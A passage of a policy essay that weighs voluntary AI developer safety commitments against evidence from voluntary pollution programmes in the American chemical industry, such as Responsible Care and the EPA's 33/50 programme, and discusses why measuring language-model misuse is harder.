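Promises by the Chinese developers themselves would work earlier, before a model is published. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. Like the Seoul signers, they promised to test their models for severe dangers and to be open about what the models can do. CAISI's tests the following year suggest that DeepSeek, at least, still lacked strong safeguards. China's required refusal rates don't make up for this, since they apply to public services in China and the test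 need not include any questions about malware.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want more. Martin's September article lists the country's top intelligence official among those worried about what advanced AI could do in cyberattacks, and Chinese hospitals and companies run vulnerable software too. A developer could usefully promise to offer each new model only through its own service for the first few months, look for misuse, and publish the weights only if it found no serious danger. The delay would sacrifice some of the speed that has made these models popular, so a developer would be more likely to agree if its competitors did the same.

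## What voluntary agreements achieved in the chemical industry

The agreements with AI developers are at most three and a half years old, and nobody counts misuse of language models well enough to show whether the agreements have reduced it. The effects of voluntary programmes in the American chemical industry are much better measured. The industry took part in two large ones around 1990, one of its own and one from the government. Economists could judge both because the law already required factories to report their pollution.

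### How the Toxics Release Inventory made plants comparable

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report each year how much of a listed chemical it releases if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant, starting with 1987. Neither programme existed then, so researchers can see how much participants released before they joined.

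Adding up the pounds would be misleading, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, gave each chemical a weight based on how much of it a company can spill before it must take emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant's total is

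*E* = Σ *w* × *e*,

where *e* is the number of pounds of each chemical released and *w* is one divided by its threshold, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

Plants also differ in size and in what they make. For each branch of the industry in each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases.

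The inventory has weaknesses. Companies estimate their own releases, and a plant that halves its output may halve its pollution without becoming any cleaner. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cites an EPA survey in which nearly 70% of plants attributed part of the change in their releases to changes in production.

### Responsible Care, the industry's own code

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care and required its members to follow it. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful ones suffered for the mistakes of others. Lenox (2004)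 points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a shared reputation also tempts companies to free-ride, enjoying the better reputation while others do the work.

The code had ten principles and over 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce their waste continually, by an amount they chose. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The White House commitments of 2023 have much the same design, since they list activities such as red-teaming without specifying what those activities should achieve.

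King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in that time, but members of the code improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

### Who joins, and why it matters

When they joined, members were already larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more for their size and branch. A simple comparison with non-members therefore suffers from selection bias, the error that arises when those who join a programme already differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, and better than it is if they join because they were going to cut pollution anyway.

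King and Lenox tried to remove the bias with a second model, which compared each company with itself over time and so cancelled out any constant differences between companies. In this model, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. However, the effect could be estimated only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore decent evidence that the code did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it did harm.

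*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, dealt with the problem differently. They looked for an instrumental variable, which here means something that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly change how much a particular plant polluted. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Following the code now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then joins the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. If plants like that one pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the cause.

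The method fails if Dow takes what it learned in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this, though such tests can't detect every case of it.

The study found that, on average, members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxic air pollution per employee. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of cuts.

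The uncorrected figures give the opposite impression. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and by only 2.6% among non-members. A likely reason is that members started out dirtier and had more cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox found that poor performers generally improved faster than good ones.

King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental programme could increase pollution because membership protects a company from criticism. A company accused of negligence can answer that it follows the industry's code, which relieves the pressure on it to do more. Neither study observed this directly, and the size of the estimated increase depends a good deal on the method.

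Responsible Care did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion can damage the company's own plant and injure its workers, while routine emissions mostly affect other people. If so, voluntary codes work better where companies bear much of the harm themselves.

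### What outside certification added

Critics had long argued that members should not assess their own performance. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that when Lenox presented the research again that year, the programme's defenders replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005, an independent auditor had to certify every member.

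Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used this change to test whether audits reduce emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory. They also used instrumental variables to correct for selection. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

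This result is disappointing for anyone who expects audits to fix a weak agreement. The audits may have had a small effect that went undetected, but a simpler explanation is that, under the programme, auditors could confirm that a company had a system for managing its waste without requiring the company to produce less of it.

### 33/50, a government request with numbers

The EPA's 33/50 programme began in February 1991. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, mercury and lead, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. In the announcement, EPA head William Reilly called the programme "a promising experiment to see if voluntary goals can work".

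Each company could choose its own target and starting year, and it did not have to explain how it would make the cuts. The nearly 1,300 companies that joined were only 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the releases because the EPA had concentrated on the largest polluters.

Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. By 1995, participants had cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%, according to the EPA's final record of the programme (EPA, 1999). The agency's figures, which include waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, also allow a comparison of the two groups before and during the programme.

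| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 935 | 562 |
| Releases in 1990 | 743 | 522 |
| Releases in 1995 | 338 | 335 |
| Average yearly fall, 1988–1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average yearly fall, 1990–1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

Total releases fell by 824 million pounds between 1988 and 1995. If participants had only matched the non-participants' rate after 1990, they would have released about 477 million pounds in 1995 instead of 338 million. The difference of 139 million pounds, about 17% of the total fall, is the most that can be credited to the programme on this comparison.

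Even that may be too generous, because participants were already cutting faster before the programme began. After it began, their yearly rate of cuts rose by 3.8 percentage points, while non-participants' rate rose by 4.9, so judged by the change in pace, the programme added nothing. This calculation is rough, because two years is a short baseline and companies that have already made the easiest cuts will find it hard to speed up.

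GAO had raised the same doubts in 1994. About 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the programme started, and about 26% came from companies that never joined. Without those companies' reductions, the programme would have missed its first target. The EPA replied that releases of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 29% from 1990 to 1992, compared with 12% for other chemicals in the inventory.

Many companies had a good reason to cut the 17 chemicals whether or not they joined the voluntary agreement. An international treaty on the ozone layer led the United States to ban production of two of the chemicals by 1996. One of them, an industrial solvent, accounts for a fifth of the total fall between 1988 and 1996. The other 15 chemicals also met the 50% goal, so the ban can't explain the whole fall. But the EPA had deliberately chosen chemicals that it was about to regulate under the Clean Air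 Act, and companies that made early cuts could get extra time to comply with the new rules.

Some of the reductions may also reflect more recycling rather than less waste, because the programme did not count waste that companies sent away for recycling. A company could therefore meet its target while producing just as much waste. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) examined this kind of substitution and the effects on different communities. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among several papers that found such programmes ineffective at best.

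Other economists found a benefit. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, argue that earlier studies had obscured the effect by treating every plant of a participating company as a participant. If a company enrols four of its ten equally large plants, and those four cut their releases by 20 percentage points more than they otherwise would have, the effect averaged over all ten plants appears to be only 8 points. Using data on which plants took part, Bi and Khanna found that releases fell significantly faster at those in the programme.

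But Vidovic and Khanna, in *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, also used plant-level participation data and did not attribute the fall to the programme. They studied only companies that had joined, and within those companies the dirtier plants were more likely to take part. Careful studies disagree, so 33/50 most plausibly had a modest effect, far smaller than the headline fall of 55% by 1995.

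### The conditions for success

The threat of regulation is the strongest common factor in this research. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) studied a later EPA programme for metal-finishing companies and found no robust effect of joining it. Emissions fell where the threat of regulation was greater, among both participants and non-participants. However, the version published in 2009 found that participants made more progress than others in the later years. If a government offers a voluntary programme while preparing a law, companies may therefore improve mainly because of the law.

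King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. According to research they cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice passed its findings on a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also small, and its companies competed little with one another. A trade association has trouble imposing such penalties itself, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. King and Lenox conclude that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press.

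In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules as a programme grows. He also says that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later results on certification make that hard to accept for emissions.

Measurable targets are necessary for judging a programme, but they don't guarantee that companies will meet them. Under 33/50, 186 companies missed measurable pledges, and their combined releases rose by 1% between 1990 and 1995. The EPA could identify these companies only because they had pledged a specific number and the inventory recorded the result. It could not penalise them, although publicity can sometimes serve as a penalty. Innes and Sam (2008) suggest that some companies joined because they expected fewer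 inspections, which the EPA denied offering.

No study has isolated the effect of any of these conditions, because programmes differ in many ways at once. The certification study comes closest, and it suggests that outside verification does little by itself. To be effective, verification probably needs a measurable target and a penalty for missing it.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

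The chemical industry's voluntary code did not reduce its members' emissions, even though chemical companies can control their pollution at the source, such as by installing a filter on a chimney. AI developers have a harder task in this respect, because misuse of language models comes from other people, who adapt when a developer stops them.

Language models also lack anything like the Toxics Release Inventory. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on what they disclosed, but no public body collects comparable figures on misuse from every developer. King and Lenox warned in 2000 that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Anyone building an inventory for AI would first have to decide what to count. Pounds of benzene can be compared across plants, but one developer may record a banned account where another records 50 blocked requests. The entries would also have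 to be weighted by severity, and no accepted scale relates a fraudulent letter to help with a pathogen.

A misuse inventory would also have the same weakness as the EU's incident reports: developers that monitor their users less would have less to report. King and Lenox had a milder version of this problem, because Responsible Care members might have appeared dirtier if they reported more carefully. But a factory can estimate its emissions from the materials it buys and sells, while a developer has no similar way to estimate the misuse it missed.

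There are also too few leading AI developers to use the same statistical methods. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme, whereas almost all leading AI developers have made commitments, leaving almost none to compare them with. However, a regulator can watch each company closely when there are so few, as was also true in the nuclear industry.

Even in the chemical industry, counting harms was a practical way to evaluate voluntary agreements only when the harms were routine. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents were too rare to show much about a single company. The study that did detect an effect on accidents needed data on nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years. Catastrophes involving language models would be even rarer and harder to study this way.
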